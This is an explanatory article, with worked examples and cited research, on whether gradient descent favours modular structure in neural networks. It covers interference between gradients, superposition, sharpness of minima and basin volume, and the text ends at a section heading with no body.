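# Does Gradient Descent Favour Modular Algorithms in Neural Networks?

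## What a module is in a trained network, and how gradient descent changes weights

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which later units take as input. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Large language models and networks with a dozen units are both trained this way.

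Networks that perform equally well on the same data can compute their answers in different ways. A network that does two tasks may use a separate module for each, meaning a part that depends on the rest of the network through few or weak connections. Or it may do both tasks using parts that mostly depend on most of the others. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent, the standard training method, favours either outcome. "Modular" here means built from separable parts and is unrelated to modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, although researchers also use modular arithmetic as a convenient test task. For example, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separable parts in networks that they had trained to add and multiply modulo 100.

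The question matters most in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. If a network's parts are separable, a researcher can study one at a time, test an explanation of it by switching it off, and edit it without breaking the rest. Otherwise, an explanation of any part has to include most of the others.

### The update rule and its biases

A loss function L turns the network's errors on a set of examples into a single number, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent then applies the update

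w ← w − η∇L

where w stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. All the weights move at once, although the gradient treats each of them as if the others stood still. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, draw out a consequence: where several changes would each lower the loss, gradient descent makes all of them, overshoots and has to correct itself.

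A network with two weights shows how gradient descent can favour one solution over another that fits equally well. Suppose its output is (w₁ + w₂)x and the target is 2x. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. The two weights always have the same gradient, so from a start at (0, 0) they increase equally and converge to (1, 1). The solution (2, 0) uses only one weight, but gradient descent cannot reach it from (0, 0) because the difference between the weights never changes.

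Nearly all training uses two refinements of gradient descent. The first is to compute the gradient at each step from a small random sample, a mini-batch, because using the whole dataset takes much more computation. This makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. The sampled gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one, and a kind of input that is missing from the batch contributes nothing to that step. The second is weight decay, which adds to the loss a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The update becomes w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L, so every weight shrinks a little at each step unless the gradient term offsets the shrinkage. In the two-weight network, the squares sum to 2 at (1, 1) and to 4 at (2, 0), so weight decay would move even a network that started at (2, 0) towards equal weights.

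This is a small case of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes such soft preferences from hard restrictions. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, cannot represent certain functions. A high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term can represent them, but fitting it to data on a straight line still gives the line. Some bias is unavoidable in large networks because, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, many solutions do well on the training data. Most of those do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training tends to find the ones that also do well on new data.

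All of this depends on more than gradient descent. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser (the exact rule for the updates), the regularisation and the loss function among the sources of a network's bias, so "gradient descent favours modules" is a claim about a whole training set-up. The optimiser also matters by itself. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence, from identical starting weights. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another's gradients, produced internal representations with fewer effective dimensions than plain stochastic gradient descent or AdamW, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight separately. In financial forecasting, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that the optimiser could determine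 which function a network learned even when the test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Equal loss therefore does not guarantee that two networks compute the same function, or that they compute it in the same way.

### Structure, function and algorithm

The simplest notion of a module concerns the wiring. A network has structural modularity if its weights form groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. The usual measure, Q, comes from the study of networks in general: it takes the share of connections that fall within groups and subtracts the share that random rewiring would put there. For two groups of equal size, each fully connected inside, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, derive

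Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

where p is the fraction of possible links between the groups that exist. Q is 0 when every link is present and ½ when none is. It measures wires and not what they carry, and two strong connections may cancel each other out.

A network is functionally modular if someone can remove, change or reuse one of its functions by acting on one part of the network, while its other functions stay intact. Neuropsychologists have long used a demanding test for this, the double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one ability and spares a second, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. Csordás and colleagues define functional modules as sets of weights rather than units, because a unit can serve as a mere "wire" through which two functions pass on different weights. They also look for two properties: different functions should use different weights, and the same function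 should use the same weights whenever it recurs. A network can have the first property without the second. For example, a network that learns addition twice, in two places, has specialised parts but doesn't reuse them.

Béna and Goodman tested whether separate wiring leads to separate functions, using two sub-networks of 100 units that each saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second otherwise. After training, they used three measures of how far each half had specialised in its own digit. On two of them, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, on a scale that ends at 0.5. That value means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. On the third measure, specialisation stayed low until about 0.4. Even at Q = 0.35, which is a high score, the halves could show little or no specialisation.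 The experiment used one small architecture and one task, but a single case is enough to show that clustered weights do not imply separate functions. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) gives a reason why wiring and function may not match: distinct functions often have to share information, and strict boundaries in the wiring can get in the way.

The same task illustrates algorithmic modularity, in which the computation splits into steps with narrow interfaces. A programmer would identify each digit separately, pass along whether it is odd or even, and then choose. Only one bit has to pass from each side to the other. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, describes the ideal as a match between the structure of the code and the structure of the problem. Code can fall short of this in two ways, because one piece may conflate two functions or one function may be spread across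 several pieces. Good structure lets programmers write pieces independently, reuse them and keep a change in one place. Whether gradient descent favours modular *algorithms* is a question about this sense of modularity, but the evidence nearly always consists of structural or functional measurements, and a conclusion about one sense may not hold for another.

### One function computed in different ways

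Suppose a network has to compute f(x₁) + g(x₂), where f and g both square their input, so the target is x₁² + x₂². Suppose also that its first units square whatever they receive. (Practical networks use other activation functions, but squares keep the arithmetic exact.) In the simplest arrangement, one unit computes a = x₁², another computes b = x₂², a linear hidden layer of two units passes a and b along unchanged, and the output adds them, so the two computations stay separate until the final sum.

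If the linear layer is rotated so that its units carry 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b, and the output weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.4 and −0.2, the output is still a + b for every input. Each hidden unit now depends on both inputs, so deleting either unit damages both f and g. But f is still separable, because it lies along the direction (0.6, −0.8) in the space of the two activations. Subtracting the component along that direction removes f and leaves g unchanged.

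A third arrangement mixes the inputs *before* the squaring. One unit computes (x₁ + x₂)², the other computes (x₁ − x₂)², and the output takes half their sum, which again gives x₁² + x₂². Any weighted sum of the two units contains x₁² and x₂² in equal amounts, so no rotation can produce a direction that carries f alone. Cutting off x₁ at the input would still remove f, but changing the outgoing weight of either unit alters what the network does with both inputs.

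| Arrangement | Hidden activations for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 | Output (normally 5) without the first hidden unit | Can one remove f at the hidden layer and keep g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate halves | 4 and 1 | 1, the correct value of g | Yes, by deleting a unit |
| Rotated linear layer | 3.2 and −2.6 | 0.52 | Yes, by deleting a direction |
| Inputs mixed before squaring | 9 and 1 | 0.5 | No |

All of these networks are perfect, so they have the same loss. Weight decay doesn't favour the rotated or the unrotated version either, because the squared weights into and out of the linear layer sum to 4 in both. A penalty on absolute values would favour the unrotated version, where they sum to 4 rather than 4.4. The rotation leaves the output unchanged only because the layer is linear. A nonlinear activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes the result.

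Rotated modules also occur in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, after training on eleven tasks from cognitive psychology. For each of two tasks that share no computation, they searched for a part of the network's activity that served the task and deleted it. Their score is higher for a clean double dissociation and lower when there is collateral damage. In networks with the S-shaped tanh activation function, deleting sets of units scored 0.00, deleting directions after a rotation scored 0.37, and deleting directions after a more general linear map scored 0.47. An experimenter who looked only at single units would have called these networks non-modular. In networks with the softplus activation function, deleting sets of units scored 0.59, higher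 than any of the tanh scores. More flexible maps have more chances to find a separation, so their higher scores call for some caution, although Saha and colleagues tested the maps on data held out from the search.

### Superposition

Another common explanation for mixed units is superposition, the name *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave to representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½. An activation function that cuts off negative values turns the −½ into 0. When two features are active together, each of them reads ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works if features are seldom active at the same time. Superposition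 also makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more, too many for each to have its own neuron.

Superposition means that features share coordinates. A network can have it and still be separable, meaning that one computation can fail while another survives. The rotated network above is separable even though every hidden unit is mixed. Separate models can even share weights. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored several models in a single set of parameters, retrieved each of them individually, and could train one for thousands of steps without much interference with the others. But Saha and colleagues point out that activity spread over many neurons need not contain any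 directions that serve only one job.

Computing in superposition is harder than storing features in it, because errors from one layer feed into the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a construction that packs T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into one network of width D, with too few neurons to give each circuit its own. Every circuit neuron has copies on several network neurons, and any two circuit neurons share at most one. As long as only z circuits are active at once, each circuit's output stays readable, up to a limit on T of roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. In a hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition*, the scheme worked where T(d/D)² stayed below 0.004. At that threshold, sharing neurons fits more circuits than giving each its own only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit.

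People designed those weights, and it is much less clear whether training produces anything similar. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one small trained network does compute in superposition, with each feature assigned to its own sparse pattern of neurons. The network was trained to minimise the fourth power of its errors. An earlier version trained on the usual squared errors had also seemed to compute in superposition, but closer analysis showed that it did not.

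### Existence, advantage and reachability

Arguments about modularity often conflate claims that need separate evidence. One is that a modular solution exists for a given task and network. For x₁² + x₂², modular solutions exist, and so do solutions without separable hidden parts. Another is that the modular solution is better, which depends on how solutions are measured. All three arrangements in the table have zero loss, but they differ in how easily someone could later replace f with another function. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that solutions composed of sub-solutions may even perform somewhat worse on a fixed objective, but adapt faster when the objective changes. If so, training on a single fixed objective would do little to favour them.

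The remaining claim is that gradient descent reaches such a solution. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions that an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach. They note that recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation, but some computations may lie beyond regions where the gradient is almost zero and training barely changes the weights. In the two-weight network, the weights (2, 0) give a perfect loss, but gradient descent starting from (0, 0) never reaches them.

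Much of the dispute is over whether the advantages of modularity would lead gradient descent to produce it. If modules are easier to repair, a network that has them will benefit over the rest of its training. But each step of gradient descent depends on the current weights and the current batch, not on later benefits. Anyone who argues from ease of repair has to explain either how a later benefit affects the present steps, or why updates would keep changing a network whose parts disrupt one another until it reaches an arrangement that further updates don't change.

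## The case for a bias towards modules: local repair, rare inputs and interference

Programmers divide large systems into modules so that a fault in one place does little damage elsewhere and takes few changes to repair. Some researchers expect trained networks to end up with modules for similar reasons.

### The analogy with software

In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, Ruthenis claims that machine-learning models, "like all software", must consist of several specialised modules. Most of the post is about how such modules would work together. If two modules with different abilities cooperate, the signals between them have to keep the same meaning each time. Ruthenis compares the modules to a customer who supplies materials and an artist who makes sculptures. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can refer to them by number, as long as neither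 changes the order. If there are too many to number, the customer has to describe a sculpture feature by feature, and the messages acquire a format. Anyone who learned the format used by two modules could read everything that passes between them, and Ruthenis expects that editing those messages would have few side effects.

This explains what modules would need to cooperate, but it assumes the model already has them. The claim that models *must* have modules is based on the comparison with software and on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world divides into high-level concepts which many different learners would discover.

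In the comments, a reader who had spent five years with the source code of InnoDB, the part of the MySQL database that stores and retrieves data, disputed the comparison. The reader thought that large working programs could easily lack clear boundaries, and gave the example of row_search_mvcc(), a function that runs in the inner loop of almost every query that reads data. After some twenty years of development, it has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. The reader argued that evolution takes the easiest local fix, which is usually to reuse an existing variable. The reader suspected that a neuron would likewise come to depend on any other neuron that carried useful information, unless the architecture prevented the connection.

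Another commenter replied that even 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, so the program may still be modular at a larger scale. The function also has comments that divide it into five phases, a division programmers evidently find useful. Its conditions typically combine four to eight terms, whereas truly non-modular code would use a large fraction of the available variables in each condition.

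MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL, contains the same function. In December 2023, Marko Mäkelä, MariaDB's lead developer for InnoDB, discussed a fault in it on a mailing list. A query that locks the rows it reads could return data that its transaction should not yet have been able to see. Mäkelä thought that a missing check after calls to two locking functions might explain the problem. But a second function, row_sel(), duplicates the code, and he wanted to see an experimental patch before judging the effect on other applications. In another message, he wrote that the two functions "should really be refactored" (reorganised without changing what they do). Duplicated code may need the same repair in two places, a problem that modularity is supposed to prevent.

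The example shows that "must" is too strong, because a heavily used program has worked for decades with a tangled function at its centre. The reply is also right that a tangle can be a matter of degree and scale. But programmers write modular code partly because people have to read it, and gradient descent has no such reason. Any bias towards modules in gradient descent would have to come from the way it changes weights.

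### From bug fixes to gradients

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) mainly ask whether language models learn to search through possible answers or plans. They expect a general-purpose search procedure to receive its target from separate machinery, because a system that has to cope with changing objectives benefits from being able to swap one part. They also argue more generally that uncommon inputs are less likely to make a modular system fail, and that developers can fix its bugs with fewer changes. They suggest that gradient descent may share programmers' bias towards modules. When dependencies spread widely through a network, more of the directions in which its weights can move will break working machinery and so raise the loss. A change to a module needs only a matching change to its API, the interface through which other parts use it.

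The post gives these arguments in a few sentences, without a derivation or experiment. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes the point about dense dependencies more technically. If the gradient for one task spreads over many weights, it overlaps more with the gradients for other tasks, while autonomous mechanisms cannot interfere with one another. But autonomy here means that one mechanism can be replaced without changing the others, so the claim that they cannot interfere nearly follows from the definition. Thomas proposes autonomy as a principle for designing better systems, which leaves open whether ordinary training moves a network towards it. Answering that requires a closer look at how one update affects the rest of the network.

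### What a step on one input does to another

Let A and B be two training examples with losses L_A and L_B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of those losses. A step of gradient descent on A alone changes the weights by −ηg_A. Expanding L_B around the current weights gives the approximate change in B's loss:

ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A·g_B + (η²/2) g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

The dot product g_A·g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The Hessian H_B is the table of second derivatives of L_B, which describes how B's loss curves as the weights change. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the first term this way for reinforcement learning, and notes that A and B can also be whole tasks or data distributions.

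In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call it transfer when the dot product is positive, meaning that learning A also improves B. They use the word "interference" only when the dot product is negative, meaning that learning A makes B worse.

If no weight affects both A and B, every product in the first term contains a zero, and the second term is also zero. The result then holds for steps of any size, because the weights that change don't affect B's output. Separate weights therefore protect B completely, which is the basis of the argument for modules.

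Now suppose that the weights overlap and that the network already fits B as well as possible. L_B is then at a minimum, so g_B is zero and the first term disappears. The second term cannot be negative, because a loss does not curve downwards at its minimum. To this order of approximation, a step on A therefore either raises B's loss or leaves it unchanged, so there can be no transfer to B. Overlap doesn't always cause harm, because the second term is zero if B's loss is flat in the direction of g_A, even when the two examples share every weight.

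The condition that the network fits B perfectly is an idealisation. Language models train with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token. *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry* (Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues, 2024) points out that fitting data perfectly under this loss would require infinitely large weights, unless the training targets are softened. In practice g_B may be small but not zero, so the dot product could still be positive or negative.

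### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Example A has the input (1, 0.5), and the model's output for it is 1 too low. Example B has the input (0, 1), and the model already gives the right output for it.

The gradient for A is −(1, 0.5), so training on A alone moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.5). Training stops when A's output has risen by 1, after the weights have changed by (0.8, 0.4), since 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. B's output depends only on the second weight, so it shifts by 0.4, and B's loss rises from 0 to ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. A single step with η = 0.8 would make the same change, and the formula gives the same loss because its first term is zero and its second is (0.8²/2) × 0.5² = 0.08.

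If training includes both examples, it has to raise A's output by 1 without changing B's. Only the change (1, 0) does this. It is slightly longer than (0.8, 0.4), the shortest change that corrects A if B is ignored.

Gradient descent finds this change through ordinary updates. Each step on A raises both weights. Each step on B then pushes the second back down but doesn't affect the first. Because the updates to the shared weight partly cancel out, what the model learns about A accumulates over many steps in the weight that B doesn't use. None of these steps depends on a later benefit. This is the most plausible account of how interference could produce separation.

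A small change to the inputs shows the limit of the account. Let B's input be (1, 1) and A's be (1, 0), with the same errors as before.

| Inputs | Trained on | Total change in weights | Shift in B's output | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.5), B = (0, 1) | A only | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| A = (1, 0.5), B = (0, 1) | A and B | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) | A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
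| A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) | A and B | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both weights change and B depends on both, but B's output stays the same because the changes cancel out. Training on both examples has removed the harm without separating the weights.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses the general form of this result. If a layer multiplies an old input x by a weight matrix W, a change ΔW does not affect the layer's output for x if ΔW·x = 0. The method therefore restricts later updates to directions perpendicular to the inputs that earlier tasks produced at each layer. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes two other methods, which modify the gradients. Orthogonal Gradient Descent removes the part of a new gradient that would change outputs for old tasks, and PCGrad removes the parts of two tasks' gradients that oppose each other. All three methods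 protect old abilities while letting tasks share weights. Interference is therefore a reason for gradient descent to find *compatible* solutions, of which modular solutions are only one kind.

### Where separate weights protect more

Learning on one input can leave the output for another unchanged because the two use separate weights, or because the effects of changes to shared weights cancel out, but cancellation is more fragile. *Distal Interference* (2024) shows that a model can learn at one point without changing its output at distant points if the gradients at those points are perpendicular to the gradient at the first. It recommends that gradients also be sparse (mostly zero), and warns that finite numerical precision and optimisers that modify the update can spoil the perpendicularity.

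The last row of the table shows how. Suppose an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, as AdamW does, halves the step for the second weight. A change of (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.5), and B's output shifts by 0.5. If A and B used separate weights, rescaling the steps could not make a step on A affect B. Modules therefore have an advantage that the plain formula leaves out, and this advantage should matter more with adaptive optimisers than with plain gradient descent. Later steps on B would still correct the shift, so the advantage is largest when B appears rarely.

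Many practical optimisers also use momentum, a running average of past gradients, which keeps weights moving in directions set by earlier batches. Even weights that A never uses can therefore move during a step on A. For this reason, *A Step Towards Forgetting* compares the displacement the optimiser actually produced, including momentum and rescaling, with the gradient of the loss.

Weight decay can make separation a disadvantage. Gradient updates for other inputs leave a separate module unchanged, but weight decay can still shrink its weights. With ηλ = 0.00001, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by about 10 per cent over 10,000 steps and about 63 per cent over 100,000. A module that serves only a rare kind of input would shrink in this way between appearances of that input. If the rare input shared weights with common ones, the gradients for the common inputs could maintain those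 weights.

### Rare inputs

The argument from rare inputs combines claims that need different support. One is that if an unusual input makes one module of a trained network fail, the others keep working, so the network's answer is only partly wrong. This may well be true, but it does little to make training favour modules. Suppose one input in 100,000 causes a failure, which adds 1 to the loss in a modular network and 5 in a densely connected one. The average losses then differ by only 0.00004. If such inputs never occur in training, they don't affect the training loss at all, so any benefit modules provide on them is accidental.

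The other claim concerns damage during training, where the interference formula applies in both directions. A rare input can disrupt common ones because the network handles it badly, so its error and gradient are large, and the formula's second term grows with the square of the gradient. In the first worked example with η = 0.1, one step on A raises B's loss by 0.00125 if A's error is 1, and by 0.125 if A's error is 10. But if B is common, it soon appears in another batch, and its own gradient starts to repair the damage. Training software also often clips gradients, which limits the length of any single step.

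Training on common inputs can also gradually weaken what the network learned about a rare one, and this is the more serious case. If a kind of input makes up one example in a million and each batch holds 1,000 examples, about 999 in 1,000 batches don't contain it. In the worked example with η = 0.1, ten consecutive steps on A shift B's output by 0.29, which is most of the 0.4 it would eventually lose. If B appeared in every batch, training would instead approach the harmless change (1, 0). The argument for modules is therefore strong for inputs that are absent from many updates in a row, but weak for inputs that are sampled often. A later section covers how much large networks forget in practice.

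Rarity works against the argument in another way. In the worked example, the separation arose because B's own updates kept pushing the second weight back. If B is rare, so are those updates, which means that the inputs that would gain most from a separate module have the least influence on how the network allocates its weights. A rare input might still end up with its own weights for a different reason, for example because its activations happen to have little in common with those of other inputs. But then the protection comes from the representation rather than from interference.

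Interference also fades as learning proceeds. In the worked example, steps on A stop once the model fits A, and after that nothing disturbs B, whether or not the weights overlap. A network that fits all its training data perfectly has zero gradient on every example, so gradient descent stops changing it. Large language models keep a substantial error on most text because no model can predict every next word, so their updates continue to disturb one another throughout training.

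### Sharing that helps

In the examples so far, B could only get worse. Early in training, when most examples can still improve, overlap can just as easily help. Riemer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sharing fewer weights reduces the potential for both interference and transfer. They recommend sharing weights where gradients agree and separating them where gradients conflict.

To encourage this, they build on Reptile, a training method that trains on several batches in sequence and then moves the original weights some fraction of the way towards the result. Riemer and colleagues approximate its objective as the sum of the batch losses minus a multiple of the dot products between the batches' gradients, so minimising it rewards agreement between gradients. If the fraction is 1, the method is the same as stochastic gradient descent.

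A calculation with two batches shows where the reward comes from. Let their gradients at the starting weights be g₁ and g₂. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, where η is the learning rate, so the gradient at the second step is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second batch's loss. Averaged over both orders of the batches, this correction moves the weights by (η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂), the direction that increases the dot product. Ordinary sequential training therefore includes a small push towards gradients that agree, which is absent when both gradients are computed at the starting point and added.

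This gives gradient descent a way to respond to interference between inputs, but the response is weak and only partly favours modules. Its size depends on η², while the main part of each step depends on η. It disappears when both gradients are zero, which is when a fitted example most needs protection. It also encourages two inputs to share weights when sharing helps both. That may still produce the kind of modules Csordás and colleagues looked for. Conflict between gradients encourages different functions to use different weights, and agreement encourages a function to use the same weights whenever it recurs. But the gradients of two inputs can also agree on weights that do several unrelated jobs, and the dot product alone doesn't distinguish this kind of useful sharing from reuse of a module.

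### Does gradient descent benefit from needing fewer changes?

A separate argument is that modular systems need fewer changes per repair, but it transfers less easily from software to neural networks. A programmer who has to edit fifty places must find each one, edit it correctly and check the result, so the work grows with the number of edits. Gradient descent computes the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network, so updating many weights takes no more computation than updating a few.

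Gradient descent also does not confine a repair to the module at fault. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two modules. Both should output 1, but the second outputs 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 too low. If each module's output is set by a single weight, both weights have the same gradient, so training on this sum raises both outputs by 0.25. The sum is now correct, but the first module, which was correct before, outputs 1.25, and the second outputs 0.75. If the training data also contain inputs that use only the first module, training on them will push its output back to 1, and the second module will then have to output 1 to keep the sum correct. Modular structure makes a local repair possible, but gradient descent needs suitable data to find it.

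The argument fits random mutation better than gradient descent. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a solution and keeps the variants that do well. A network might have two identical modules and a final step that produces useless output whenever their results differ. A mutation that changes only one copy ruins the output, and a random mutation is very unlikely to change both copies in the same way. The arrangement therefore seems safe from a genetic algorithm, but gradient descent can still change it, because moving both copies together lowers the loss and the gradient points in that direction.

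To see how far this contrast goes, let the copies' outputs be u and v, and let the loss be

½((u + v)/2 − 1)² + 50(u − v)²

The first part is smallest when the average output is 1, and the second heavily penalises any difference between the copies. At u = v = 0 the loss is 0.5. A mutation that raises u alone by 0.1 increases the loss to about 0.95, so the algorithm rejects it. Gradient descent changes u and v by equal steps, so the penalty stays at zero until they reach the solution at u = v = 1.

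But a very small mutation can lower the loss. If u alone rises by less than about 0.01, the average improves by more than the penalty grows. The algorithm can then accept the change, raise v to match in a later mutation, and repeat. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows more generally that, in the limit of small mutations, a simple genetic algorithm that keeps the best of a parent and its mutated copies behaves like gradient descent with a limit on the step size and added random noise. On average, it follows the gradient. Coupled changes are difficult for a mutation mainly when the mutation is large compared with the range over which the loss is roughly linear.

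The result weakens the contrast, but it doesn't restore the original argument. Both methods can make many coordinated changes if the steps are small enough. Making each change difficult also isn't enough to produce modules, since genetic algorithms with one fixed goal often evolve densely connected networks.

### Why coupled changes can still be costly

The argument is easier to defend if we measure the difficulty of a change by the number of training steps it takes instead of the number of weights it alters. In the example with two copies, each step of gradient descent multiplies any small difference between u and v by 1 − 200η. If η exceeds 0.01, the difference grows without limit, so the penalty sets a maximum learning rate. Just below that rate, each step removes only about half a per cent of the error in the average, so halving the error takes about 140 steps. Without the penalty, a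 learning rate of 2 would remove the whole error in one step. Gradient descent can therefore change both copies together, but the penalty makes the change slow.

NicholasKees and janus's remark about directions that break machinery makes most sense in these terms. The gradient at a point accounts for the slope in every direction, so gradient descent doesn't find harmful directions by trial and error. However, the slope is accurate only near the current weights. Strong dependencies between parts of the network make it change quickly, so a step that would be safe in a loosely coupled network can overshoot in a tightly coupled one. If the whole network shares one learning rate, improvements that need little coordination will tend to come first, and they may leave less error for those that need more to correct.

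That would be a real bias towards weak dependencies, although it would depend on the optimiser. Shampoo, for example, should make coordinated changes easier, because it allows for interactions between weights. Rescaling each weight separately would not help, because u and v always need the same scale and the difficulty is in the difference between them. If the bias towards modules comes from curvature, networks trained with Shampoo should be less modular than those trained with simpler optimisers, other things being equal.

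Sampling noise makes the problem worse. If different batches push u and v apart by only 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5, as much as the whole error at the start. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that stochastic gradient descent leaves a region of low loss exponentially fast if the landscape there is too sharp. It measures sharpness by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Off-diagonal entries describe how the slope for one weight depends on another weight, so such dependencies raise the norm if the diagonal stays the same. For two weights with diagonal entries of 1, the norm is about 1.4 if the off-diagonal entries are 0 and about 1.9 if they are 0.9.

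A region can still be sharp when the weights don't depend on each other, because the loss can be steep in each of two independent weights. The analysis also assumes that the size of the noise is proportional to the loss, so the noise shrinks towards zero as the network approaches a perfect fit. A preference for flat regions may favour modules indirectly if modular solutions tend to lie in broad minima, but that is a separate claim with its own evidence.

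One result appears to point the other way. Dexter and colleagues studied when stochastic gradient descent stays near a solution that fits every example. They compared two extreme cases, one where all examples curve the loss in the same direction of weight space, and one where each example curves it in a different direction, as it would if every example used separate weights. For the same overall sharpness, the solution is less stable in the second case. They proved that training diverges if the sharpness of the average loss exceeds 2/η, and that it also diverges above a second threshold, which is lower when the examples' curvatures have less in common. With 100 examples in batches of 10 and no overlap, the second threshold is 1/(3η), a sixth of the first.

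This happens because a small batch misses most of the examples' directions and takes a much larger step in the ones it includes. With full batches, an example's direction gets a small correction at every step. With batches of 10 from 100 examples, it gets no correction in nine steps out of ten, and a correction ten times as large in the other.

How much this counts against modules depends on whether the comparison is at equal overall sharpness or equal curvature per example. For 100 separate examples to produce the same overall sharpness as 100 overlapping ones, each has to be 100 times as sharply curved. If every example has the same curvature a instead, the shared direction is stable as long as ηa stays below 2, while separate directions are stable until ηa reaches twice the batch size, so separation makes training more stable. Sampling noise therefore favours modules only if separating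 the examples doesn't make each of them much more sensitive to its own weights.

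## The case from broad minima

Another argument for a bias towards modules is based on how much of weight space each kind of solution fills. If one kind fills far more than another, training may be more likely to end there. If modular solutions fill more of the space, gradient descent would tend to produce modules even if nothing ever needed repair. *Selection Theorems* collects the posts of a project that worked on this idea. John Wentworth mentored the project, which began at AI Safety Camp in 2022 and looked for factors that select for modularity in learned systems.

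### Measuring breadth

Suppose a network has n weights and training has reached a minimum with zero loss. As in the interference formula, only the second-order term remains there, so after a small move δ the loss is approximately

L ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss stays below a small threshold ε for a distance of √(2ε/h) either way. The eigenvectors of H are n perpendicular directions whose curvatures, the eigenvalues, don't interact. The low-loss region is therefore an ellipsoid with n such half-widths. Its volume is proportional to their product, and since the product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H,

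V(ε) = c (2ε)^(n/2) det(H)^(−1/2)

where c depends only on n. Quadrupling one curvature halves the volume.

The formula needs H to have full rank, meaning that no eigenvalue is zero. A single zero eigenvalue makes the computed volume infinite. A commenter in *hessian and basin volume* calls such infinities spurious, because a zero second derivative shows only that the bottom of the basin is flatter than a parabola.

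### What makes a minimum flat

For squared error, H has a simple form at a perfect fit. Let s(x) be the gradient of the network's *output* on input x, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then

H = Σₓ s(x)s(x)ᵀ

The full second derivative contains another term, but it vanishes because it is multiplied by the errors, which are all zero. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, a post from the 2022 project, uses this form to explain the breadth of minima. Each entry of s(x) is a function of x, and the post treats these functions as the network's features.

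The post's example is f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose features are 1, x and cos x. If the only training inputs are 0 and 2π, cos x equals 1 at both, so raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves both outputs unchanged. The network has three weights but only two independent features on these data, so it has one flat direction. In general, the number of flat directions is the number of weights minus the number of independent features, at least to second order. In the remaining directions, smaller features mean gentler curvature. A minimum is therefore broad if the network has few independent features or small ones.

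The result assumes a perfect fit, a single output number and weight changes small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. A commenter on the post pointed out that other loss functions add their own curvature to the sum, so the simple form holds only for squared error. The commenter also questioned the word "feature". In the example, the output is linear in the weights, so its derivatives are recognisable functions of the input. In a deep network, the derivatives depend on all the other weights and need not match any property of the input that the network represents.

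### Are modular solutions broader?

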